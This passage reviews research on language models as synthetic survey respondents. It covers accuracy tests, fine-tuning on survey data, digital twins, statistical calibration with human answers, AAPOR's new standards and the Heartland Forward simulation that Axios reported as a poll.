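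Bickley also reports that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples, but Shor and colleagues found lower accuracy for Republicans when they compared levels of support. A model can estimate a group's opinions poorly and still predict fairly well how a message will change them, so a good result on one task doesn't imply a good result on the other.

Two further studies asked models to forecast results without simulating respondents. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, used one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. One experiment is a narrow basis for comparing models, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is very large.

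The most recent test best guards against models recalling published results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used preregistered studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, which would be about 1 point on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20. Small errors are easy to achieve when most effects are small, so Vivalt also tested two simple rules, predicting no effect every time and predicting the average effect of the other papers. The models did substantially better than both. Their mean error was larger, at 0.093, which means a minority of forecasts missed by a lot.

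### Outside the United States

The polls in these tests were all American, and in American politics one trait with two main values predicts a great deal. Most democracies have more parties than that, which makes a voter's choice harder to guess and simple agreement harder to interpret. When von der Heyde and colleagues compared synthetic voters with respondents to the German Longitudinal Election Study, they therefore reported F1 scores as well as the share of matching votes, according to Shor and colleagues. The F1 score for a party is

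F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's predicted voters for a party who voted for it, and recall is the share of the party's actual voters whom the model identified. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people vote for a small party, and a model predicts that 50 people do, 20 of them correctly. It has correctly classified 89% of the sample as supporters or non-supporters, but its precision is 0.4 and its recall 0.2, so its F1 score is only 0.27. A model's overall match could still be respectable if it identified the big parties' voters but missed most of the others.

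Testing a single configuration is also risky in a country where nobody knows which one works. For Chile, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, generated 189,696 synthetic profiles, 1,482 for each of 128 combinations of prompt, model and question. Researchers can compare these combinations to see whether a good match depends on the model or on the question, which a single successful run would not show.

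In the November 2026 study of 28 European countries, synthetic respondents were weakest at reproducing differences between countries. Nationality accounted for a much smaller share of the predictable differences between synthetic respondents than between real ones. Two synthetic respondents with the same values but different nationalities would therefore tend to give answers that are too similar, relative to the other differences between respondents. This is a problem for researchers who use synthetic respondents to compare countries.

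## Models trained on survey answers or given interviews

Most synthetic respondents in these studies came from a general-purpose model given a short persona. Some researchers have supplied much more information, by training a model further on what a population wrote or answered, or by putting a long interview or hundreds of a person's earlier answers in the prompt.

### Tweets from two parties

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, started with GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained one copy on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on 4.7 million by Democrats, identifying each user's party from the politicians they followed. The tweets ended on 10 April 2020, the day the ANES began a survey in which 3,080 Americans rated 30 public figures and groups on the feeling thermometer.

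The researchers had each model complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and used software to classify every completion as positive, neutral or negative. They predicted that the party whose model wrote more favourably about someone would also rate that person more warmly. Over five runs, these predictions were correct for an average of 97% of the 30 items.

A keyword search did nearly as well. The researchers looked up each name in the tweets, compared the two parties' tone, and got 28 of the 30 right. Always answering "Democrats" would have gotten 21 right. About two-thirds of the trained models' completions already appeared in the training tweets, so the models were partly doing a keyword search too. The test also covers only which party feels warmer toward each name, so a model could pass it while getting the size of every gap wrong.

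### Three kinds of missing answer

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on survey answers instead. They used 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey, answered by 68,846 people between 1972 and 2021, and reduced every answer to one of two sides, such as agree or disagree. An open language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the wording of each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A smaller network learned similar lists for each respondent and each year from the survey answers, then combined the three lists to estimate the probability that a given person would agree. This method used the person's own answers to other questions instead of a persona.

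Kim and Lee tested the system on three tasks:

- Missing answers: they hid a random tenth of all individual answers, as if some people had skipped some questions.
- Missing years: they hid every answer to a question from particular years, as if the survey had not asked it then.
- Questions never asked: they hid every answer to a tenth of the questions.

They measured accuracy for individuals by AUC, the chance that the model predicts a higher probability of agreement for a randomly chosen "agree" answer than for a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results from the 2026 version of the paper.

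| Task | AUC for individuals | Correlation between predicted and real toplines | Toplines within 5 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 92 |
| Missing years | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 74 |
| Questions never asked | 0.701 | 0.68 | 18 |

Accuracy drops on the last task because the training data contains no answers to the question. In the other two tasks, the model can learn who tends to agree, and roughly how many do, from other people's answers or from answers in other years. For a new question it has only the wording, and similarly worded questions can get very different levels of agreement. For example, many more Americans support legal abortion when the mother's health is in danger than support allowing it for any reason.

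Comparisons with other systems fit this explanation. Matrix factorisation, a statistical method that does not use the wording of questions, scored 0.856 on missing answers, almost as high as the language model. On questions never asked, the choice of language model mattered a great deal, and a smaller one, RoBERTa-large, scored only 0.573. Answers to these hidden questions were probably easier to predict than answers on a new subject would be, because the survey often includes several questions on the same subject.

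The model's predictions for missing years were almost as close to outside polls as the General Social Survey's own results were. Kim and Lee found 624 cases in which another organisation had asked a similar question in a year when the survey had not. The predictions differed from those polls by 12.0 points on average. When the survey and another poll had asked a similar question in the same year, their results differed by 11.2 points. Such a large gap between real surveys suggests that the questions were only loosely matched.

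### Training on response distributions

Two teams took a more direct approach in February 2025 and trained models to output a group's whole response distribution. The prompt names a group and asks a question. The researchers read the model's answer probabilities, compare them with the group's real answers and adjust the model to reduce the difference. Both teams minimised the KL divergence:

loss = average over questions and groups of KL(people‖model)

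Because the human distribution comes first, the loss is large when the model gives almost no probability to a common answer. For a group that splits 60/40, a model that predicts 99/1 has a loss of 1.18, compared with 0.02 for one that predicts 50/50. The objective therefore penalises the excessive certainty that audits had found in chat models.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries, then tested the models on other countries and other questions. The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 would be a perfect match. For the middle column, the researchers replaced the country in each prompt with a random one.

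| Test | Before training | After training, random country in prompt | After training, right country in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

The model did worse on new questions than on new countries, as Kim and Lee's results would suggest. Most of the improvement remained when the prompt named a random country, and naming the right one added only 0.02 to 0.06, so the model had mainly learned how people in general tend to answer such questions. Its predictions still varied less from country to country than the real answers did.

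Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did the same for groups within the United States. Their training set, part of a collection called SubPOP, has 3,229 Pew questions with answers from 22 groups. They tested four base models on about 500 OpinionQA questions not in the training set and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey.

For Llama 3 70B, the average Wasserstein distance on the OpinionQA questions fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would give a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same human respondents would give 0.031. The distance also fell on another organisation's questions, from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey. Across the four models, the reported distances on OpinionQA fell by 32% to 40%, although the paper's abstract gives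 a maximum of 46%.

The gain also extended to groups outside the training data. For groups it had trained on, Llama 2 7B closed 47% of the gap between its score before this training and the human sample's. For new groups, such as people aged 18 to 29, it closed about 43% to 45%. More data would help only slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to improve from 0.096 to 0.07.

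This kind of training deals with one question and one group at a time. The objective doesn't reward a model for combining answers the way real individuals do, so the training doesn't address the unrealistic links between opinions that other researchers have found in synthetic respondents.

A general-purpose model has since outperformed a specially trained one on new questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator trained on European surveys and measures its error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. On held-out questions from survey families it had trained on, the simulator's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had a few examples in the prompt and no special training.

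### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate particular people. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and other tests, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers put each person's transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and asked it to answer as that person.

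People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers compared the model with each participant's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model gets right / share of answers the participant repeats

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that in the first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, this ratio was about 0.85 with interviews and 0.70 with demographic prompts. If participants repeat 80% of their answers, a ratio of 0.85 means that the model got 68% of the answers right, not 85%.

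In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a revision that used Claude Opus 5.5 and left out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. The table shows its results for the remaining 150 questions, with each accuracy divided by the participants' average consistency of 79.5%.

| Method | Right answers (%) | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 | 0.44 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 0.75 |
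| Model with demographics | 60.4 | 0.76 |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3 | 0.87 |
| Model with interview | 69.4 | 0.87 |
| Model with both | 72.8 | 0.92 |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5 | 1.00 |

The ratio can give weak methods high scores. Giving every participant the most common answer scores 0.75 without using any information about individuals, and the demographic persona scored barely higher. The interview added about 10 percentage points, half the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

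The score can also exceed 1. If a person has an 80% chance of answering yes each time, they repeat their answer 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 1.18.

The interview didn't need to be so long, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript. Ordinary survey answers worked as well as the interview, but they had the advantage of including answers to closely related questions. For example, a model predicting someone's view of premarital sex could use that person's view of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16.

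Using both sources together also made the synthetic answers more varied, raising their standard deviation from 70% of the human figure with demographics to 87%. But the extra information didn't help the model predict choices in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time.

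Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### Digital twins with a correlation of 0.20

Researchers call a synthetic copy of a particular person a digital twin, although Verasight used the term for synthetic adults it built from census records. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a large public dataset for building twins of particular people, with more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions.

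In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025) used this dataset to build twins and ran 19 preregistered studies on both the twins and the people they copied. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.20 across the outcomes, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 94% of them.

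This is compatible with a normalised accuracy of 0.85 because the two numbers measure different things. Suppose 160 of 200 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no, while their twins answer yes 180 times and no 20 times, and 9 of the twins' 20 noes are right.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Twins that match their person | 79% |
| Normalised accuracy, if people repeat 85% of their answers | 0.93 |
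| Correlation between people and twins | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation, people / twins | 0.40 / 0.30 |

The same twins have a high normalised accuracy, a low correlation and too little variation. Most matches occur because most people and most twins say yes. The correlation is low because most twins of people who say no still say yes. Answering yes for everyone would match 80% of the people, slightly more than the twins do.

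The measures don't explain the whole difference. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the model with both interview and survey answers did distinguish between people, with an estimated underlying (polychoric) correlation of 0.64 with the participants on questions with ordered answers. That model was newer than the ones available to Peng and colleagues in 2025, and its task was probably easier. It predicted social attitudes from other statements about them, while many of the twins had to predict reactions to a specific article or job from answers to unrelated questions. The economic games, where richer information didn't help either, were also very different from anything the participants had discussed.

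Twins can reproduce an experiment's average result even when their answers tell us almost nothing about how the individuals they represent differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports 12 comparisons based on the same public dataset. In a test of framing, where the wording of a choice changes people's decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, but the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003 after controlling for other variables. In another test, this correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12, but the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. The median correlation across all 12 was 0.03.

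### Comparisons with cheaper methods

If a researcher already has some people's answers to a question, an ordinary statistical model can predict everyone else's. Park and colleagues trained one such model, a set of decision trees, on the other participants' demographics and survey answers. It got 72.6% of the answers right, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 when given the interview and survey answers. The researchers also trained an open language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, and it did better than both, at 75.2%. Trained the same way with only demographics, it got 62.2%, so most of the advantage came from the detailed information about each person.

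Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, made a similar comparison using a 2024 election survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. They gave three open models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict the answers to 14 others. They also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same information plus about 960 other people's answers to the 14 questions.

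| Method | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6 |
| Logistic regression on demographics | 47.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1 |
| Random forest | 58.3 |

Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without training on anyone's answers. But the prompt included the population's response distribution for each question, so a model could have scored about 46.6% by always picking the most common answer. The best language model beat that baseline by 5.5 points, and the random forest beat it by 11.7.

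The largest gap was on the central question in Taiwanese politics, where people place themselves on an 11-point scale from independence to unification. The language models averaged 23% and the random forest scored 56%. Ku and colleagues think that positions on the scale are hard to predict from other answers and that safety training may have made the models more cautious. Removing the models' tendency to refuse raised one model's score on this question but lowered another's, so the evidence for the safety-training explanation is weak.

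The random forest had its own drawback. Its answers had 72% of the human standard deviation, compared with 84% for Qwen3.5.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, used a baseline that predicts a respondent's answers without using answers from other people. It combines each question with each possible answer to form a sentence, such as "I agree that using the car would be enjoyable". Software then converts the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the answer most similar to something the respondent has already said. The baseline uses no other information about the subject.

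The researchers compared it with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small on two surveys, a published one about automated cars and an unpublished one about light electric vehicles. They gave each method 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers and had it predict the rest.

On the published survey, all three language models beat the baseline every time. On the unpublished one, none clearly beat it with only 20% of the answers (about four). With 50%, Gemini and GPT were clearly better, and with 80%, only Gemini was. The baseline did about equally well on both surveys, which suggests that the unpublished questions were not simply harder to connect by their wording. The language models' training data may have included the published survey data, or it may just have included more text about automated cars. The results can't separate these explanations because the two surveys covered different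 subjects.

A language model is most useful when there are too few human answers to train a statistical model. Kim and Lee's missing-years task shows this most clearly, because 60% of the questions in their data appeared in only one year. For questions with one year of training data, the average error was 5 points for their system and 22 points for matrix factorisation, and a trend line was impossible to fit. With two years of data, their system was slightly more accurate than the best trend line. With more than two years, a simple trend line for each question predicted public opinion about as well as the language model.

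## Statistical methods and professional standards for validation

In most of these studies, researchers compared synthetic answers with existing human answers. But anyone who wants to use synthetic answers in practice has a question that nobody has yet asked people. A good match on old questions doesn't establish that the answers to a new one are right.

### Trusting the model or correcting it

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of using a language model's survey answers. A researcher can check the model's answers against people's on some questions, then rely on the model alone for related ones. Alternatively, the researcher can also ask a small number of people the new question and use their answers to correct the model's, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration.

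Relying on the model alone is safe only under two conditions. The first is that the model's training text contained neither the test questions nor the new ones. Otherwise, a good score may reflect memorised results. Developers of the largest commercial models publish only the date their training text ends, so a researcher can meet this condition only with newer questions or with a model whose training text is public. The one alternative is to list every question of interest in advance and test the model on a random selection. The model's accuracy on the selection is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the answers.

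The second condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes, and a model predicts 90% of individuals correctly in each party. If all its errors turn a Democrat's no into a yes or a Republican's yes into a no, the estimates will be 70% and 30%, which doubles the gap between the parties. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time instead of 95%.

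Researchers can check this condition only by collecting human answers to the new question, and once they have enough answers, they no longer need the model. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider validation on past data unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, however closely the model matched earlier human answers.

They are more open to using models for pilots, in which a researcher simulates many possible studies and runs only the promising ones on people. For this to work, the model has to distinguish real effects from absent ones. In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments by Cui and colleagues (2025), models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. Suppose 10 of a researcher's 100 ideas are right, and the researcher tests them all on a model with both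 of these rates. About 8 of the right ideas and 75 of the wrong ones would pass, so an idea that passed would be no more likely to be right than one picked at random. The two maximums may come from different models, though, and some of the original human studies probably missed real effects. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may also work better than selecting those with significant results, given the high correlations that Hewitt and colleagues found.

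### How the correction works

The correction starts from a simple identity. The average human answer equals the average model answer plus the average difference between the two:

average(person) = average(model) + average(person − model)

The researcher can estimate the model's average very precisely by generating thousands of synthetic answers. Estimating the difference requires people who have answered the question themselves and for whom the model has also produced an answer. With N synthetic answers and n such people,

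estimate = average of the N synthetic answers + average of (person − model) over the n people

Suppose 58% of 10,000 synthetic answers are yes. For 500 people, the researcher has both synthetic and human answers, and 60% of the synthetic answers are yes, compared with 52% of the human ones. The synthetic figure is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 8 = 50%. This equals 52 + (58 − 60), which starts from the human result instead. The synthetic figure is 2 points higher for the 500 people than for the wider population, so the researcher lowers their human result by 2 points, much as a pollster reweights a sample with too many graduates.

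The method works even if the model is inaccurate or biased. But it assumes that the 500 people come from the same population as the 10,000 profiles, or that weighting can make them comparable. It also assumes that nobody used the 500 people's answers to train the model, and that the researcher used the same model and prompt for both groups.

If the two groups don't overlap, the uncertainty has two parts:

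(standard error)² = variance(model) / N + variance(person − model) / n

Suppose the model and the person disagree in 20% of cases. The variance of the difference is then 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194, and the standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points from the 500 human answers alone. Achieving the same reduction by interviewing more people would take about 100 extra respondents. Pew pays its panelists an average of $11 per survey, so using the model instead would save about $1,100 in payments.

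The same correction makes the estimate worse when the model is less accurate. In this example, the researcher would do better to ignore a model that disagrees with the person in more than about 24% of cases. That standard is demanding, since Claude 3 Haiku, the most accurate of about 30 models tested by Shor and colleagues, disagreed with people on 28% of policy questions.

A method called prediction-powered inference deals with this by applying only part of the adjustment:

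estimate = 52 + λ × (58 − 60)

When λ is 0, the estimate is the human result alone, and when λ is 1, it includes the full correction. The researcher picks the λ that gives the smallest standard error. The table shows both versions for the same example at different rates of disagreement. For comparison, the estimate from the 500 people alone has a standard error of 2.2 points.

| Model and person disagree (%) | Standard error, full correction (points) | Worth this many people | Best λ | Standard error, best λ (points) | Worth this many people |
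|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1,180 | 0.79 | 1.4 | 1,330 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 610 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 770 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 410 | 0.39 | 2.1 | 590 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 310 | 0.19 | 2.2 | 520 |

With a very large number of synthetic answers and the best λ, n people are worth

n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers for the same people. This is why individual accuracy matters even to a researcher who wants only a topline. With the correlation of about 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found between people and their digital twins, 1,000 people would be worth about 1,040.

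In practice, the gains from calibration have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues (2025) added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Better models would help, but people's answers to the same question change from one occasion to the next, which limits how well any model can predict them. Calibration is most attractive when extra precision is valuable and respondents are expensive, as in some health research.

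### How to spend scarce human answers

A researcher who can collect only a few human answers could use them to train the model or to correct its results. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested both uses on three questions. One, from a national health survey, asked how many calories people had eaten in a day. The other two, from Pew's panel, asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' and to rate how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The researchers used four fairly small models and corrected the results with 100 human answers per question.

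The table gives averages over the three questions. The error is the distance between the estimate and the full survey's result, as a percentage of that result. The last column shows the increase in the effective number of respondents.

| How the synthetic answers were made | Error, model alone (%) | Error after correction with best λ (%) | Gain over the 100 people alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 55.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
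| Prompt with a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Model trained on earlier waves of the same survey | 34.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Model trained on the SubPOP collection | 86.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The correction removed most of the error, but nearly all of the improvement came from the human answers. The 100 people alone would have given an unbiased estimate, and adding the models' answers made it only as precise as a survey of 101 to 107 people, on average. The largest gain was 14%, on the calorie question. When the researchers applied the full correction instead of choosing λ, all four methods did worse than the 100 people alone, with average losses of 32% to 43%.

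Training on earlier waves brought the model's average closest to the human average before correction, but it was not the most useful method afterwards. The correction removes error in the average, so a model helps more if it predicts which people will give higher answers than others. Personas based on earlier answers apparently did this better.

Krsteski and colleagues found that researchers with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for correction. They argue against the common practice of using them all for training, because that leaves none for measuring the model's remaining error. The training answers can't be reused for this, since a model will look more accurate on answers it has already seen.

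Correcting a model's estimate for the whole population doesn't necessarily correct its estimates for subgroups. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026), a population-level correction reduced the bias for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. A researcher who needs subgroup results has to correct each subgroup's estimate using answers from its own members. If a subgroup has 50 people who split evenly on a question, the human result alone has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and a model that adds a few per cent to the effective sample size barely reduces that error.

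### When to abandon a synthetic panel

Tigre and Souto, who work at Recast and Dell Technologies, propose a rule for deciding whether to trust a panel, correct it or abandon it. They distinguish two kinds of error. A panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or give the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting can correct the mix, as silicon sampling does, but correcting wrong answers requires human answers to the same question.

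Their diagnostics check whether the panel covers the kinds of people in the target population, whether the model's answers match those of similar real people, and whether different models give similar answers. Failing one check can be enough to reject a panel. To trust a panel that passes them all, the researcher also needs human answers to the target question that weren't used to build it. The conclusion applies only to the kind of question, population, model version and prompt tested.

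Their conditions for correction are stricter than those in the worked example because they account for people who don't respond. The researcher needs a list of everyone invited, a record of who responded, and the respondents' answers. Everyone must have had some chance of responding, and among people with the same recorded traits, those who responded must not differ in their opinions from those who didn't.

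When Tigre and Souto simulated surveys that met these conditions, the corrected estimates had little bias as long as they had correctly modelled either who responds or what people answer. The 95% confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow, containing the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When people's willingness to respond depended on their answers, the intervals almost never contained the true value. Synthetic respondents therefore don't solve the problem of nonresponse that made them attractive to pollsters. If the 500 people in the worked example are unusual in ways that their recorded traits don't capture, the corrected estimate will still reflect those differences.

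They also applied the diagnostics to real data. The ANES comparison failed within subgroups. On the Twin-2K-500 data, the digital twins showed no failure on pricing questions for the whole sample, but they did not meet the standard for trust for targeted subgroups or on behavioural tasks.

The task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) takes a looser approach. Rothschild and colleagues list four things to evaluate: whether the model is doing the intended task, how well it does it, how much the results change with the prompt or model, and whether the results stay the same over time. The third item covers what Cummins calls analytic flexibility. Like Argyle and colleagues' criteria for algorithmic fidelity, the list has no passing thresholds. It is easier to apply across different kinds of study than Tigre and Souto's rule, but it also makes it easier for researchers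 to declare success.

### A simulation that Axios reported as a poll

In March 2026, a news story showed how easily synthetic results can pass for human ones. Heartland Forward, an American think tank, had commissioned research on maternal health from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates people with AI. *AI polls are fake polls*, published in Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, put the company's valuation at $1 billion. On 19 March, the news site Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. The story referred to findings that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses, but did not mention that the people were simulated.

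Leif Weatherby of the Digital Theory Lab and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drew attention to the Axios story in a *New York Times* essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*. Axios had already added an editor's note, quoted in Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, that the story had been "updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm".

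Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) discloses at the end that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". But it calls the result a poll, refers to "respondents" and gives percentages to one decimal place, such as 52.6% who trust physicians. It also reports that nearly 60% have experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. Simulated people have no pregnancies or relatives, so this figure can only estimate what real people have experienced. Models may be especially bad at such estimates, since a question about inadequate medical care produced one of the largest errors in Verasight's tests.

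On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated the simulated result that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, attributing it to the think tank.

In July, the same Heartland Forward project commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% said maternal health in America needs to improve, and 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. The simulation had also found broad support for action, but the reported questions differ, so the survey can't confirm or refute the simulation's numbers.

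### AAPOR's report and its new code

AAPOR (2026) released the task force's report on 8 May. Its position on synthetic answers depends on what researchers use them for.

Rothschild and colleagues see a use for language models in testing a questionnaire before fieldwork. A model can fill in the questionnaire hundreds of times and expose faulty routing, such as a path that skips a question or sends the respondent in a loop, without having to think like a person. The task force also mentions testing for ambiguous wording. The case for this is weaker, because models in the wording experiments often reacted to changes that people ignore and failed to react to changes that affect people.

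Rothschild and colleagues consider filling in missing answers more consequential. Pollsters already do this with statistical models whose assumptions others can inspect, but a prompted language model's assumptions are hidden. The risk grows when the survey has few or no people from the group in question, or when the researcher uses the model to infer change over time. They suggest comparing the language model's results with those of ordinary statistical methods.

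They warn most strongly about data with no human respondents at all. They avoid the term "synthetic sample" because nobody has sampled anything, and say a study should ideally include at least some people for comparison. They also doubt that the usual framework for survey error applies, since statisticians built it around human respondents.

The report asks researchers who use AI to conduct interviews, answer surveys or analyse data to disclose what the AI did, how humans checked its work, and how many humans responded. It advises against reporting the number of synthetic respondents, because that number reveals little about quality. Its example statement for a study with 500 synthetic responses says that such data can't have a margin of error. A longer, optional list includes the model version, settings, dates and prompts. The task force urges journals to make this list compulsory. In May,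 AAPOR was still developing an online tool that would take researchers through the checklist in a few minutes and help them write a methods statement.

Some of these recommendations are now part of AAPOR's code of ethics. Members voted on a revision between 6 and 26 May (AAPOR, *Your Vote Matters*, 2026), and the amended code dates from June (AAPOR, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, 2026). It says that "poll", "survey" and similar terms imply mainly human respondents and "should not be used to describe data created through artificial intelligence". Researchers must identify any AI-generated cases and explain how they made them. ESOMAR, the international market research body, had adopted a revision of its own code a year earlier (ESOMAR, 2025). According to Daily Research News Online, that revision includes definitions and duties for synthetic data and personas.

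The rule about names addresses the problem in the Axios case better than disclosure alone would. Heartland Forward's release did disclose the simulation, but a journalist who saw the word "poll" had little reason to read the description at the end. However, the code is a pledge by AAPOR's members and does not directly bind think tanks or news sites. Readers also cannot tell from an honest label whether the numbers are right.

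### Arguments about replacing respondents

Defenders of synthetic respondents point first to their low cost and speed, which let researchers test dozens of messages or questionnaires before paying for a single interview. Researchers cited by Hullman and colleagues add that simulated people don't tire of long questionnaires and can stand in for groups that are hard to recruit, such as elites and small minorities. Defenders also argue on ethical grounds that simulations could explore experiments that would harm real participants, such as new versions of the Stanford prison experiment. But in such cases researchers have few or no human answers they can use to check or correct the model.

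Heartland Forward goes further in its release, claiming that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to "bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects". Simulated people don't get tired, but the claim about bias is hard to reconcile with evidence that models react to the order of the answer options and to who seems to be asking, and that they have their own biases about groups.

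An essay from Harvard's Ash Center responds to the objection that models are out of date. An AI agent can look up current information before it replies, so each member of a simulated panel could see the same news and social media as the people it represents. Verasight's June 2026 test suggests that this is difficult, since adding a summary of current news made most answers worse. But Verasight used the same summary for everyone, while the essay proposes a different mix of sources for each group.

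FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages American polls, argued in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), published the week after the Axios story, that a poll exists to hear from people. Greater accuracy alone can't answer this objection, because predicting what someone would say does not give that person a say, even when the prediction is right. The essay's author, who has also written research reports on synthetic respondents, accepts that simulations may become very accurate. But the essay describes polls as a way for voters to speak to their government, and cites the political scientist Sidney Verba's view that they give everyone an equal chance to take part.

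Pollsters also use models to estimate the opinions of people they didn't reach, and with Pew's cumulative response rate at 3%, that is nearly everyone. But their estimates start from some people's actual answers to the question, so unexpected answers change the estimate. A simulation without human answers can't be corrected in this way.

FiftyPlusOne also objects on statistical grounds. Averaging polls works because pollsters interview different people and make partly different mistakes. Generating 50,000 synthetic respondents instead of 500 adds no information about the public, and different companies' simulations may share the same errors because they draw on similar data. If simulations are based on polls and some of those polls are synthetic, the averages could drift from public opinion without anyone noticing.

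The site therefore excludes all synthetic results, including those that mix human and simulated respondents. The statistical case for excluding a mixture is weaker when the estimate is properly corrected, because it then rests on a known number of human answers and has a standard error that an averaging model can use. But if a company simply adds simulated people to a small human sample, the extra cases make the result look more precise while pulling it towards the language model's errors.

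The democratic objection matters more for some uses than for others. A company that tests 50 slogans on a model before showing the best three to customers does not deprive anyone of a say. But when an organisation tells legislators that 78.8% of Americans support more federal funding, as Heartland Forward's release does, it claims to speak for people who were not surveyed.
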